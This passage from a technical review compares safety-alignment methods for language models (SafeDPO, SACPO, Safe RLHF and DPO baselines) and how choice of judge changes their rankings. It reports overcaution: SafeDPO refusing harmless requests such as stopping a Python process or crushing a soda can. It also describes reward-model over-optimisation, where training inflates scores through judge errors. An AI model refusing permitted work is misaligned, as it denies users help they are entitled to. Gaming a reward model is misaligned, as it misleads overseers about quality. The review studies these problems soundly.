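*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) made that comparison for models that act through software tools. Plaut used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one and then the other in both orders, and on both at once. For training on both at once, the preferred answer was the one with the higher average score. In the two-stage runs, the second stage used the first-stage model as its reference and kept the same β, which is SACPO's schedule with λ = 1.

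Safety and helpfulness traded off along roughly one straight line across all the configurations ($R^2$ = 0.77), including training on both at once. Although the training data contained answers that were both safe and helpful, neither mixed nor sequential training was clearly better, which makes a single mixed run a serious alternative. When safety came first, 84 per cent of the safety gain remained after the helpfulness stage. The tasks were mostly legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously, such as deleting files to free disk space, so the result may not apply to chatbots that must refuse harmful questions.

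Wachi and colleagues repeated the helpfulness-then-safety schedule on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's preference data and on Pythia-6.9B with PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. In both cases, the helpfulness stage made the model more harmful, and the safety stage then made it less harmful than it was at the start. They compared each model only with its starting point, so the results show that the schedule works on other models but not that it beats an alternative.

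### The released models under new tests

Kim and colleagues later tested the public SACPO and P-SACPO models alongside their own rerun of Safe RLHF. LY Corporation's *SACPO Model Card* identifies the first as the version with β/λ = 0.025, and its *P-SACPO Model Card* identifies the second as the merge with $q$ = 0.75, so both sets of results cover the same two models. The Safe RLHF row, however, combines two different models, because the 2024 test used Beaver-v1 and the later one used the rerun.

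| Model | Helpfulness win rate, 2024 | Harmlessness win rate, 2024 | Normalised helpfulness, rerun | Harmless ratio, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 59.6% | 69.2% | 4.23 | 89.0% |
| SACPO | 68.5% | 80.5% | 2.80 | 89.6% |
| P-SACPO | 76.4% | 76.8% | 3.88 | 85.5% |

In the rerun, SACPO was as safe as Safe RLHF but less helpful, and P-SACPO was slightly behind on both measures. With about 800 test prompts, SACPO's 0.6-point lead in harmless ratio is well within sampling error, and P-SACPO's 3.5-point deficit is at the edge of it. The helpfulness gaps are also uncertain, because Safe RLHF averaged only 3.25 over three seeds, which is slightly above SACPO and slightly below P-SACPO. SACPO's average cost was lower, at −4.34 against −3.63 for the main Safe RLHF run, so its safe answers may be safer.

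The change of judge doesn't fully explain the lost lead. Those figures come from the Safe RLHF project's unified reward and cost models, but Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4, the judge in the original paper. GPT-4 rated 96.6 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 96.1 per cent for SACPO and 94.1 per cent for P-SACPO, and its helpfulness scores for the three were within 0.1 points of one another on a ten-point scale. The prompts, the scoring format and the Safe RLHF model had all changed, and any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Nearly every answer was rated safe, which also made it hard for this test to distinguish the models.

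Kim and colleagues' GPT-5.1 comparisons are less favourable to SACPO, though indirect, since they compare each model with SafeDPO. Safe RLHF beat SafeDPO in 36 per cent of harmlessness comparisons and 34 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, SACPO in 20 and 24 per cent, and P-SACPO in 22 and 29 per cent. Safe RLHF still had the highest share of helpfulness wins when Kim and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers were safe, so its advantage does not come merely from a judge marking down unsafe answers.

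The two SACPO models had a disadvantage in these tests because they derive from PKU-Alignment's *alpaca-7b-reproduced*, which is based on the first LLaMA. Kim and colleagues started Safe RLHF from a version based on Llama 2, which they first fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. A better starting model could account for some of Safe RLHF's helpfulness. The unified reward model also scored helpfulness on mostly risky prompts, while the 2024 win rates measured it on ordinary requests. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the AlpacaEval test, so P-SACPO's 17-point lead there, the only one large enough to be convincing, has been neither confirmed nor contradicted.

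SACPO looks about as safe as Safe RLHF, and any advantage in helpfulness depends on the prompts and may be limited to everyday ones. The claim that SACPO beats Safe RLHF on both measures therefore does not hold.

Pandit and colleagues compared SACPO with their own fixed-penalty method on 1,172 prompts. They counted 922 of SACPO's answers (79 per cent) as safe, about as many as for their own model. Of SACPO's safe answers, 783 were also helpful. Their model averaged 0.62 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, against SACPO's 0.43. They also report that their model did much better on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, but that measure used the same penalty weight as their training (λ = 20), which favours their method. They did not include Safe RLHF in this test.

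SACPO's shorter training time is easier to establish. Its two stages together took about two hours, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten in Kim and colleagues' rerun. The hardware was not identical, but SACPO skips the slow PPO stage.

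## SafeDPO against three ways of labelling data for plain DPO

Safe RLHF, C-DPO and SACPO all let helpfulness outweigh harm if λ is small enough. SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, bans unsafe answers altogether. It trains the model to follow this ban in a single DPO run, with no reward model, cost model or λ, and needs only helpfulness labels and a safe-or-unsafe flag on each answer. Kim and colleagues also trained plain DPO on three kinds of label, so much of the effect of the labels can be separated from the effect of the loss.

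### From a ban to a relabelling rule

The derivation starts by writing the ban into the reward:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best model for this reward, less the KL penalty, has the same form as the DPO solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so this model never gives an unsafe answer. It divides the probability among the safe answers as plain DPO would. If A and B are the only possible answers, it always gives B, whatever β is.

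SafeDPO uses only the sign of the cost. If A's cost were +0.1 instead of +3, C-DPO with λ = 0.3 would score A at 1.97 and rank it above B, which scores 1.1, but SafeDPO would still exclude A. SafeDPO also gives no extra credit for a very low cost, so it has no safety compensation.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a finite penalty $C$ on every unsafe answer comes as close to the ban as one likes. Suppose that rewards span a range $R$ and that the reference model gives a safe answer with probability at least $\delta$ on every prompt. The best model then gives unsafe answers with total probability at most $\varepsilon$ once

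$$C \ge R + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, a penalty of 1.96 is enough to hold A to 1 per cent. If the reference model gave the safe answer only once in a thousand times, a penalty of 2.65 would be enough. The ideal solution is therefore easy to define and needs no extreme numbers, but it is hard to reach by training on pairs.

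Kim and colleagues turn the ideal solution into a training method by putting $r_c$ into the Bradley-Terry model and asking which answer would win each pair.

- *Both answers are safe.* Their rewards are unchanged, so SafeDPO keeps the helpfulness label.
- *One answer is safe and the other unsafe.* The safe answer wins with probability one. SafeDPO keeps the label if it already favours the safe answer and swaps it otherwise.
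- *Both answers are unsafe.* Both rewards are minus infinity and their difference is undefined. SafeDPO drops the pair, because the best model would give neither answer.

SafeDPO then applies the original DPO loss to the resulting pairs. In the running example, annotators preferred A, so SafeDPO swaps the label and trains the model to prefer B.

At this point SafeDPO is plain DPO on relabelled data, with no safety term in the loss. The derivation contributes a reason for choosing these labels.

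Swapping labels does change how β works. When annotators compare two safe answers, their disagreements limit how far DPO should widen the log-ratio gap between the answers. For example, a reward difference of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of 15 nats at β = 0.1. In a safe-unsafe pair, the safe answer now always gets the preferred label, so the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β. The same thing happened in the C-DPO experiment, where the higher-scoring answer always got the preferred label.

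#### Two versions of the rule

Versions of the paper treat pairs with two unsafe answers differently. In the May 2025 preprint, Kim and colleagues keep these pairs and their helpfulness labels. Keeping them is supported under any finite penalty, because the two penalties cancel and the more helpful answer should still rank higher. Under a strict ban, dropping them loses nothing, since the model never gives either answer and their order is irrelevant.

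The choice could matter for a real model, because keeping pairs with two unsafe answers teaches it to prefer a detailed harmful answer to a vague one. Yet the results for the margin, the model sizes, the repeated runs and the training time are identical in the two versions, so they may come from either rule. Kim and colleagues do not compare the two rules or report how many such pairs the dataset contains.

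### The safety margin

Kim and colleagues expected that relabelling alone might suppress unsafe answers only gradually, so they added a margin Δ:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\Big).$$

Here $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. After relabelling, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 for every safe-unsafe pair and 0 for every pair of safe answers, so the margin affects only the safe-unsafe pairs.

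Let $G$ be the gap between the two log-ratios, in nats. Each training step pushes the two answers apart with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\Delta - \beta G)$. In plain DPO, Δ = 0, so the sigmoid starts at one half and shrinks as the gap grows. The main experiment uses β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, so the sigmoid falls to one half only when the gap reaches 100 nats.

| Log-ratio gap | Weight at Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = 10 | Weight at Δ = 50 |
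|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 nats | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 500 nats | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The margin only doubles the gradient at the first step. Its main effect comes later, when it keeps the gradient large long after plain DPO's would have nearly vanished. A gap of 100 nats means the odds of the safe answer against the unsafe one have grown by a factor of about $10^{43}$. This is less extreme than it looks because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If an unsafe answer has 100 tokens, each needs to become only 2.7 times less likely on average.

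The margin also changes how much each kind of pair influences training. Pairs of safe answers get no margin, so their influence fades at the usual rate, while safe-unsafe pairs keep theirs for longer. Plain DPO might achieve much of this by giving safe-unsafe pairs more weight or including them more often, though each pair's influence would still fade as its gap grew.

#### Too large a margin

At Δ = 50, the weight would not fall to one half until the gap reached 500 nats. In the 100-token example, each token of the unsafe answer would have to become nearly 150 times less likely. In practice the weight stays at one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely at a constant rate. This is a form of unlikelihood training, which Rafailov and colleagues had found to produce degenerate text. Kim and colleagues report that helpfulness deteriorated at Δ =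 50, but give no figure. They recommend values of 10 or less.

The deterioration also suggests how far training goes at Δ = 10. The weights at Δ = 10 and Δ = 50 differ by less than 2 per cent up to a gap of 60 nats, so the two settings could hardly produce different models unless some gaps grew larger than that. Training at Δ = 10 therefore probably makes some unsafe answers far less likely, although Kim and colleagues do not report the gaps.

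#### Does the margin leave the optimum unchanged?

Kim and colleagues prove that SafeDPO has the same set of best models for every Δ. The ideal model gives unsafe answers probability zero, so the gap on a safe-unsafe pair is already infinite, and requiring it to be wider by Δ does not change which models are best.

The proof is correct for perfect flags and unlimited training, but neither condition holds in practice. If the flags were reversed on one in ten otherwise identical pairs, adding a margin of Δ = 10 would raise the best gap from about 22 nats to 121. Training also stops at a finite gap, and the margin affects its size. The margin is better understood as a setting that changes the finished model, which is how Kim and colleagues use it in their experiments.

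### The main comparison

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and the three plain-DPO baselines from the same fine-tuned Alpaca-7B that they used for Safe RLHF. All four runs used the same β, learning rate and batch size, and made three passes over the data. Each model then answered 798 test prompts, and the unified reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers.

| Model | Harmless ratio | Normalised helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
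|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 37.6% | 10.00 | −2.23 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 49.8% | 9.08 | −0.20 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 75.7% | 0.52 | 3.14 |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 96.9% | 4.61 | 5.97 |

Training on helpfulness alone made the model less safe than it was before, as expected when the preferred answer is often harmful. DPO-SAFEBETTER, which filters out the pairs whose preferred answer is harmful, recovered 12 points of harmless ratio and lowered helpfulness by less than a point, which is a good trade-off. But half of the answers were still unsafe. The filter avoids training the model to prefer unsafe answers, but it also removes the pairs that matter most for safety, in which the unsafe answer is the more helpful one.

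SafeDPO beat DPO-HARMLESS on both measures. On 172 prompts, SafeDPO gave a safe answer and DPO-HARMLESS gave an unsafe one, while the reverse happened on three. Sampling error in the prompts cannot explain a difference that large, and variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain it.

SafeDPO was far safer than DPO-HELPFUL and DPO-SAFEBETTER but kept less than half of DPO-HELPFUL's gain in helpfulness. The loss is partly due to the test, which lowers the helpfulness score when a model refuses a risky prompt. SafeDPO also didn't fully prevent unsafe answers, as it is meant to. The cost model rated 25 of its 798 answers unsafe, although GPT-4 found none.

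### Separating the swap from the margin

SafeDPO changes the labels and the loss together, so the main comparison cannot show which change produced the gain. Kim and colleagues partly separated the two effects by adding the margin to each plain-DPO baseline. Each cell of the table below gives the harmless ratio, then normalised helpfulness.

| Labels | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
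| DPO-HELPFUL | 38.6%, 10.00 | 43.8%, 9.98 | 49.5%, 9.60 | 51.6%, 9.18 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 50.5%, 9.04 | 56.0%, 8.84 | 60.5%, 8.90 | 62.1%, 8.82 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 76.8%, 1.04 | 86.3%, 1.62 | 90.1%, 3.11 | 93.9%, 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | plot only | plot only | plot only | 97.2%, 4.86 |

The figures for the same model differ slightly from those in the main comparison. SafeDPO's harmless ratio, for example, is 97.2 per cent here and 96.9 per cent there.

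#### The effect of swapping

DPO-SAFEBETTER and SafeDPO treat most pairs alike. Under the published rules, both keep pairs of safe answers with their helpfulness labels, keep pairs in which a safe answer beat an unsafe one, and drop pairs of unsafe answers. They differ only on pairs like A and B, which DPO-SAFEBETTER drops and SafeDPO swaps. At Δ = 10, the swapped pairs therefore account for a rise in harmless ratio from 62 to 97 per cent and a fall in helpfulness from 8.8 to 4.9. DPO-SAFEBETTER was also trained on fewer pairs, and so for fewer steps, but that could hardly account for the 35-point rise in harmless ratio.

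The swap also has a large effect without the margin. Kim and colleagues report SafeDPO's scores at Δ = 0 only in a plot, but they describe its harmless ratio and helpfulness as comparable to Safe RLHF's, which were 89 per cent and 4.23 in their main run. DPO-SAFEBETTER without a margin reached a harmless ratio of 50 per cent. Plain DPO can therefore get most of SafeDPO's safety gain from the labels alone.

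On these figures, the margin would further cut the share of unsafe answers from about 11 per cent to 3 per cent, a worthwhile improvement. The estimate is rough because "comparable" could mean a few points higher or lower.

#### A margin without swapped labels

The DPO-HELPFUL row is the most relevant to whether a safety term in the loss can replace relabelling. When an unsafe answer has the preferred label and the rejected answer is safe, the margin changes sign and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta G + \Delta)$. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the model that minimises this loss is exactly the one that maximises reward minus a penalty of Δ for every unsafe answer. Nguyen and colleagues later derived the same term from such a penalty, with swapping and dropping as substitutes for a very large penalty.

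In theory, the margin should make DPO-HELPFUL safe without relabelling. For A and B, with Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, the best model favours B by 85 nats. But in the experiment, DPO-HELPFUL with this margin gave safe answers only 52 per cent of the time.

The explanation is probably the same as for MODPO, whose loss has the same form. On a pair labelled in A's favour, the gradient weight at the start of training is now about 0.005 per cent. Training therefore hardly uses the pair, and the model has to learn to prefer B from other pairs, whereas swapping the label teaches it that preference directly.

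Here a theoretically sound safety term achieved little on the original labels, whereas relabelling worked well even without the term. This comparison is stronger evidence that labels matter than the one between SafeDPO and an ordinary DPO-HELPFUL model, because its two sides had the same margin.

#### A margin with harmlessness labels

The margin worked much better on DPO-HARMLESS, which already prefers the safe answer in every safe-unsafe pair. It raised the harmless ratio from 77 to 94 per cent and, more surprisingly, helpfulness from 1.0 to 3.4. One possible reason is that the margin makes the safe-unsafe pairs dominate training, so the harmlessness rankings of two safe answers count for less. Those rankings may favour bland answers over informative ones.

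Kim and colleagues conclude from these tests that the margin alone is insufficient and that the relabelling is the key factor. The results for DPO-HELPFUL and DPO-SAFEBETTER support this conclusion. But for DPO-HARMLESS, adding the margin closed more than four-fifths of the safety gap to SafeDPO. With the margin, DPO-HARMLESS gave 49 unsafe answers in 800, against 22 in 798 for SafeDPO, and the two still differed by about 1.4 points in helpfulness. The difference in unsafe answers is larger than sampling error in the prompts would normally produce, but as far as they report, Kim and colleagues trained each of these DPO models only once, and another seed could change the difference.

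This remaining difference must come from the pairs whose answers have the same flag, because the two methods label all other pairs the same way. For two safe answers, SafeDPO prefers the more helpful one and DPO-HARMLESS the one ranked safer, which could explain the difference in helpfulness. For two unsafe answers, DPO-HARMLESS prefers the less harmful one, while SafeDPO as published drops the pair. Such pairs may be common, since *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* counted far more unsafe preferred answers than safe ones in a larger dataset from the same group. Dropping them may explain SafeDPO's advantage in safety, but only if Kim and colleagues used that rule in the experiments. If they used the preprint's rule, SafeDPO trained on these pairs too, with labels that took less account of harm.

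### Controls that are still missing

Kim and colleagues tested filtering, but they did not train plain DPO on the safe-unsafe pairs alone, with the safe answer always preferred. This baseline would show whether SafeDPO gains anything from also learning which of two safe answers is more helpful. If a model trained only on safe-unsafe pairs scored as high for helpfulness, most of SafeDPO's 4.6 points would come from learning to give safe answers. This is possible, since DPO-HARMLESS reached 3.4 with a margin and no helpfulness labels. Cherednichenko and Klypa later built safe-over-unsafe pairs from the same dataset for their plain-DPO baseline. Qi and colleagues' relabelled DPO model is closer to SafeDPO without a margin, although they used a cost model to choose which pairs to swap.

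Another control, which would have taken only a few training runs, is plain DPO with a lower β. At a gap of 100 nats, plain DPO has a gradient weight of 0.27 with β = 0.01, compared with 0.00005 with β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore keeps the gradient from vanishing, much as the margin does, but it also affects pairs of safe answers. Wachi and colleagues used β = 0.01 for their DPO model trained on harmlessness labels. Kim and colleagues tried several values of Δ but used β = 0.1 for every DPO model, so they may have compared a tuned SafeDPO with baselines that stopped learning too early.

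The plain-DPO baselines also lack repeated runs, since Kim and colleagues used three seeds only for SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. The main gaps are too large for this to matter much, but it makes smaller gaps harder to interpret. DPO-HARMLESS without a margin scored 0.52 for helpfulness in the main comparison and 1.04 in the margin test, which suggests that differences of half a point mean little.

### Over-refusal on XSTest

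Kim and colleagues also ran their models on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

| Model | Over-refusal, safe prompts | Harmless ratio, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-HELPFUL | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, compared with 37 for DPO-HARMLESS and 28 for SACPO. But it refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 10 for DPO-HARMLESS and 6 for SACPO. These differences in refusals are unlikely to be due to chance. With only 200 unsafe prompts tested, SafeDPO's true rate of unsafe answers to questions of this kind could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

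The refusals are easy to recognise as mistakes. SafeDPO advised against killing a Python process, a routine task for a programmer, and suggested consulting an IT professional. It warned that crushing an empty soda can was dangerous and recommended adult supervision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model may react to words such as "kill" and "crush" rather than to the meaning of the request. They defend some other refusals, including one to a request for Princess Leia's private email address, because an invented address might belong to a real person. That argument is reasonable for requests of this kind, but it does not justify the soda can refusal.

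On their conference poster, Kim and colleagues describe "conservativeness" as a drawback of strict safety, and in the paper they attribute the over-refusal to the ban. They argue that an average limit leaves some probability on doubtful answers and so makes a model less cautious in borderline cases. But their own derivation suggests another cause, because if every plausible answer to a harmless prompt is safe, $r_c$ equals $r$ for all of them and the ban changes nothing. The ideal SafeDPO model would explain how to stop a Python process as readily as the ideal DPO-HELPFUL model.

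The over-refusal must therefore come from how the model generalises from its training pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF-30K consists mostly of risky questions, so it has few examples of harmless requests that contain an alarming word. The margin may make this worse by pushing against unsafe answers so hard and for so long that the model also learns to avoid harmless answers with similar wording. Kim and colleagues report XSTest results for only one version of SafeDPO and did not run the test on DPO-HARMLESS with a margin. Running XSTest on SafeDPO at Δ = 0 would show whether the relabelled data alone lead to as many refusals.

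As remedies to try in future work, they suggest adding data designed to reduce excessive caution or replacing the DPO loss with one like IPO's. Kim and colleagues' preprint gives the IPO loss as $(\beta G - 1)^2$. With β = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a gap of 10 nats, so it would stop pushing a swapped pair apart at that point. However, adding a margin of 10 would move that point to 110 nats and bring back much of the pressure the new loss was meant to limit.

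## How the choice of judge changes the ranking

Kim and colleagues had several judges score the same trained models, so training cannot explain why a model ranks high under one judge and low under another. The table shows helpfulness as judged by the Safe RLHF project's version 1.0 reward model, its later unified reward model, GPT-4, and five people who rated only three of the models.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Unified | GPT-4 (1 to 10) | People (answers rated helpful) |
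|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.25 | 86.8% |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.32 | – |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 8.5 | 9.1 | 5.43 | – |
| DPO-HARMLESS | −0.4 | 0.5 | 6.69 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 21.0 | 4.2 | 7.68 | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 2.5 | 4.6 | 8.14 | 49.9% |

A different model ranks first in each of the table's four columns. Kim and colleagues rescaled the version 1.0 scores so that the lowest model got 0 and the highest got 10, which gives Safe RLHF 10 and SafeDPO 1.3. The table converts those scores to the scale of the unified column, where the starting model has 0 and DPO-HELPFUL has 10.

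### Over-optimising a judge

A reward model only approximates its annotators' preferences. The one that Dai and colleagues trained in their first round of Safe RLHF agreed with the annotators on 78 per cent of test pairs. PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, even when the reward model has scored them too highly. After enough training, much of the score of the model being trained may come from these errors. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure improves more slowly or even falls.

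Suppose that adding a stock closing sentence to answer B, the safe answer in the running pair, raises its reward from 0.5 to 1.5, although people see no improvement. With β = 0.1, the best model for that reward favours the longer version by a factor of about 22,000. A judge that also rewards the stock sentence will then rate the trained model as much more helpful, while a judge that doesn't will score it no higher than before.

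The version 1.0 reward model has many of the same weaknesses as the reward model used in Kim and colleagues' Safe RLHF run, because, as they point out, the two have nearly identical training data, architecture and settings. When they switched to the unified judge, Safe RLHF's score fell from 21.0 to 4.2 on the common scale, while the scores of DPO-SAFEBETTER and DPO-HARMLESS each moved by less than a point. SafeDPO's score rose by two points, so the judges also differ in ways unrelated to over-optimisation, but a 17-point fall is too large to attribute to those differences alone.

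The cost models show the same pattern. Under both version 1.0 and the unified model, SafeDPO's average harmlessness is higher than DPO-HARMLESS's by about half the gap between DPO-HELPFUL and DPO-HARMLESS. Safe RLHF's is higher than DPO-HARMLESS's by slightly more than the full gap under version 1.0, but by only a tenth of it under the unified model.

The choice of judge affects the harmless ratio much less. Safe RLHF scored 91 per cent with version 1.0 and 89 per cent with the unified model, and SafeDPO scored higher both times. Over-optimisation seems to have made Safe RLHF's safe answers look safer without producing many more of them. Kim and colleagues write that Safe RLHF appears to outperform every baseline under the version 1.0 judges, but on safety this is true only of the average score.

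The unified models, described as independent evaluators, are only partly independent. The Safe RLHF team trained them too, on PKU-SafeRLHF data, according to PKU-Alignment's model cards, *Beaver's Cost Model* and *Beaver's Reward Model*. SafeDPO and plain DPO do not train against a reward model, so they cannot exploit its mistakes directly, but they can learn the same annotator habits as the judge.

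### When a judge treats unsafe answers as unhelpful

GPT-4 has no connection with the Safe RLHF annotations, but its helpfulness scores largely measure safety. DPO-HELPFUL ranks first for helpfulness under the unified reward model but second to last under GPT-4. Across all eight models that Kim and colleagues scored, including the two SACPO models, GPT-4's helpfulness scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with its own harmless ratios and only 0.12 with the unified reward model's helpfulness scores.

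In one example, a user asked for the best scams to take people's money. DPO-HELPFUL described eight scams, and GPT-4 rated its answer 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, depending on the instructions GPT-4 was given. SafeDPO advised against scams and suggested starting a business or selling things online, and GPT-4 rated its answer between 8 and 10. A developer may want a judge to reward SafeDPO's answer, but these scores don't measure how much helpfulness a safety method sacrifices.

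The judge's instructions encourage some of this mixing of helpfulness and harmlessness. In their harmlessness prompt, Kim and colleagues tell GPT-4 that an already safe answer should also try to be more helpful. Their helpfulness prompt doesn't mention safety, but its criteria include professionalism and understanding of context, so the judge can mark down a harmful answer on those grounds.

Changing the judge's prompt can also change the ranking. Kim and colleagues compared the helpfulness of five models with that of the starting model, using their own prompt, one from the Safe RLHF paper and one from the CAN paper. With these prompts, in that order, SafeDPO won 84, 92 and 92 per cent of the comparisons, and Safe RLHF won 78, 86 and 68 per cent. Ranked by wins minus losses, SafeDPO came first and DPO-HELPFUL last with all three prompts. Safe RLHF came second with the first two prompts but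 fourth with the CAN prompt, behind DPO-SAFEBETTER and DPO-HARMLESS.

Verdicts on answers from safety-trained models seem especially sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one small judge model classified about 2.5 million answers using three versions of a prompt. The three verdicts matched for 80 per cent of answers that complied with the request, but for only 62 per cent of refusals and 48 per cent of safe redirections, which steer the user towards something harmless. The judge did not see the users' requests, which probably made redirections harder to recognise.

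Judges also react to the typical phrases of a refusal. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models to judge pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The apology did not make the answer any safer, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic version, whose wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. The effect was smaller when the answers came from two different models, but for five of the judges, adding apologies to one model's answers still raised its win rate by 10 points or more.

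### Comparing only safe answers

To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare SafeDPO's answers with each baseline's and then kept only the pairs in which it judged both answers safe. There were few ties, so 50 per cent in this table would mean the two models were about equally helpful.

| Baseline | SafeDPO more helpful, all pairs | SafeDPO more helpful, both answers safe |
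|---|---|---|
| DPO-HELPFUL | 84.5% | 62.1% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 83.4% | 82.3% |
| Safe RLHF | 65.9% | 59.7% |
| SACPO | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| P-SACPO | 70.8% | 68.2% |

DPO-HELPFUL won 37.5 per cent of the safe pairs, and Safe RLHF won 40.3 per cent. Restricting the comparison to safe pairs removed nearly two-thirds of SafeDPO's lead over DPO-HELPFUL, so most of that lead came from the judge penalizing unsafe answers. The restriction hardly affected SafeDPO's lead over DPO-HARMLESS, which was not trained on helpfulness labels.

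Kim and colleagues conclude that SafeDPO's remaining lead reflects genuine improvements in helpfulness, but choosing pairs by how the models answered creates a selection effect. If DPO-HELPFUL gives answer A from the running pair and SafeDPO gives answer B, the filter drops the comparison because A is unsafe. The filter therefore removes the cases in which DPO-HELPFUL does best by the annotators' standard. It keeps DPO-HELPFUL's safe answers to risky questions, which may be unusually vague.

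The filter also leaves a different set of questions for each baseline. The published percentages imply that about 285 of 800 pairs remain for DPO-HELPFUL. Far more must remain for Safe RLHF, since most of its answers are safe. The figures of 62.1 and 59.7 per cent therefore do not mean that Safe RLHF is more helpful than DPO-HELPFUL. A better test would use one set of questions that every model answered safely or, better still, ordinary requests chosen before anyone saw the answers.

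A judge may still prefer the more moralising of two safe answers. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models rated refusals on ethical grounds, such as "that may be harmful", significantly more favourably than human users did. It found no such difference for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data. If SafeDPO refuses more often than Safe RLHF, as it did on the harmless XSTest prompts, this bias could account for some of its lead.

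A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. For nine of the 11 judges tested by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, swapping the order changed a model's win rate by 4 to 29 points. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they ran the comparisons in both orders. SafeDPO comes first in their only full example, and the GPT-4 models in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test favoured the second answer, so the bias may have worked against SafeDPO. Nobody has tested GPT-5.1 for this bias in the same way. Correcting for order might erase a 60 to 40 lead, but probably not one of 82 to 17.

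### What the human raters found

The most surprising ranking came from the human raters, who found the starting model by far the most helpful, at 87 per cent, although it was safe only 43 per cent of the time. Safe RLHF and SafeDPO were both about 50 per cent helpful.

The raters' instructions explain much of this result. Kim and colleagues told them to judge helpfulness without considering safety. For example, if a question was about how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, raters were to mark advice on avoiding detection as helpful but harmful, and advice on managing frustration as harmless but not helpful. Under this rule, a model that declines a harmful request always loses a point for helpfulness. The scores near 50 per cent may therefore reflect the proportion of harmful questions as much as the quality of the answers.

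Kim and colleagues say that annotators of the Safe RLHF data often called the second kind of answer both safe and helpful. The written BeaverTails rule is closer to the rule Kim and colleagues gave their own raters, but annotators do not always follow written rules. This would explain why the unified reward model ranked the starting model last for helpfulness while the human raters ranked it first.

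If each model's 200 answers (two per question) are independent, the margin of error on the difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is about 5 percentage points for safety and 10 for helpfulness. If a model's two answers to a question tend to get the same rating, the margins could be as high as 7 and 14 points. These margins rule out a large difference in safety, but one of the methods could be 10 points more helpful than the other. The starting model differs from both methods by at least 37 points on each measure, which is far outside the margins.

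Human raters do not always agree either. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), three people labelled 1,000 answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and all three chose the same label for 726.

The main gap in the human evaluation is that it includes no version of plain DPO. Every comparison of SafeDPO with the original loss trained on other labels therefore relies on an automatic judge.

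### How large a difference has to be

Several recent studies measure how often safety judges disagree. In the most relevant, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano matched the human safe-or-unsafe label on 91.9 per cent of 16,422 PKU-SafeRLHF answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84.

Two judges can agree on most answers and still disagree about which ones are unsafe. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used two judges to check a safety-trained model's answers to 400 HarmBench prompts. The classifier Llama Guard marked 62 unsafe, and a judge based on DeepSeek marked 49. They agreed on 90 per cent of the answers, but of the 75 that either judge marked unsafe, both marked only 36. For a model that is already about 95 per cent safe, the measured failure rate may depend heavily on the choice of judge.

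Errors do not necessarily create a false difference between two models. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe answers and misses a share $m$ of unsafe ones, and both shares are the same for both models, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - f - m) \times \text{true gap}.$$

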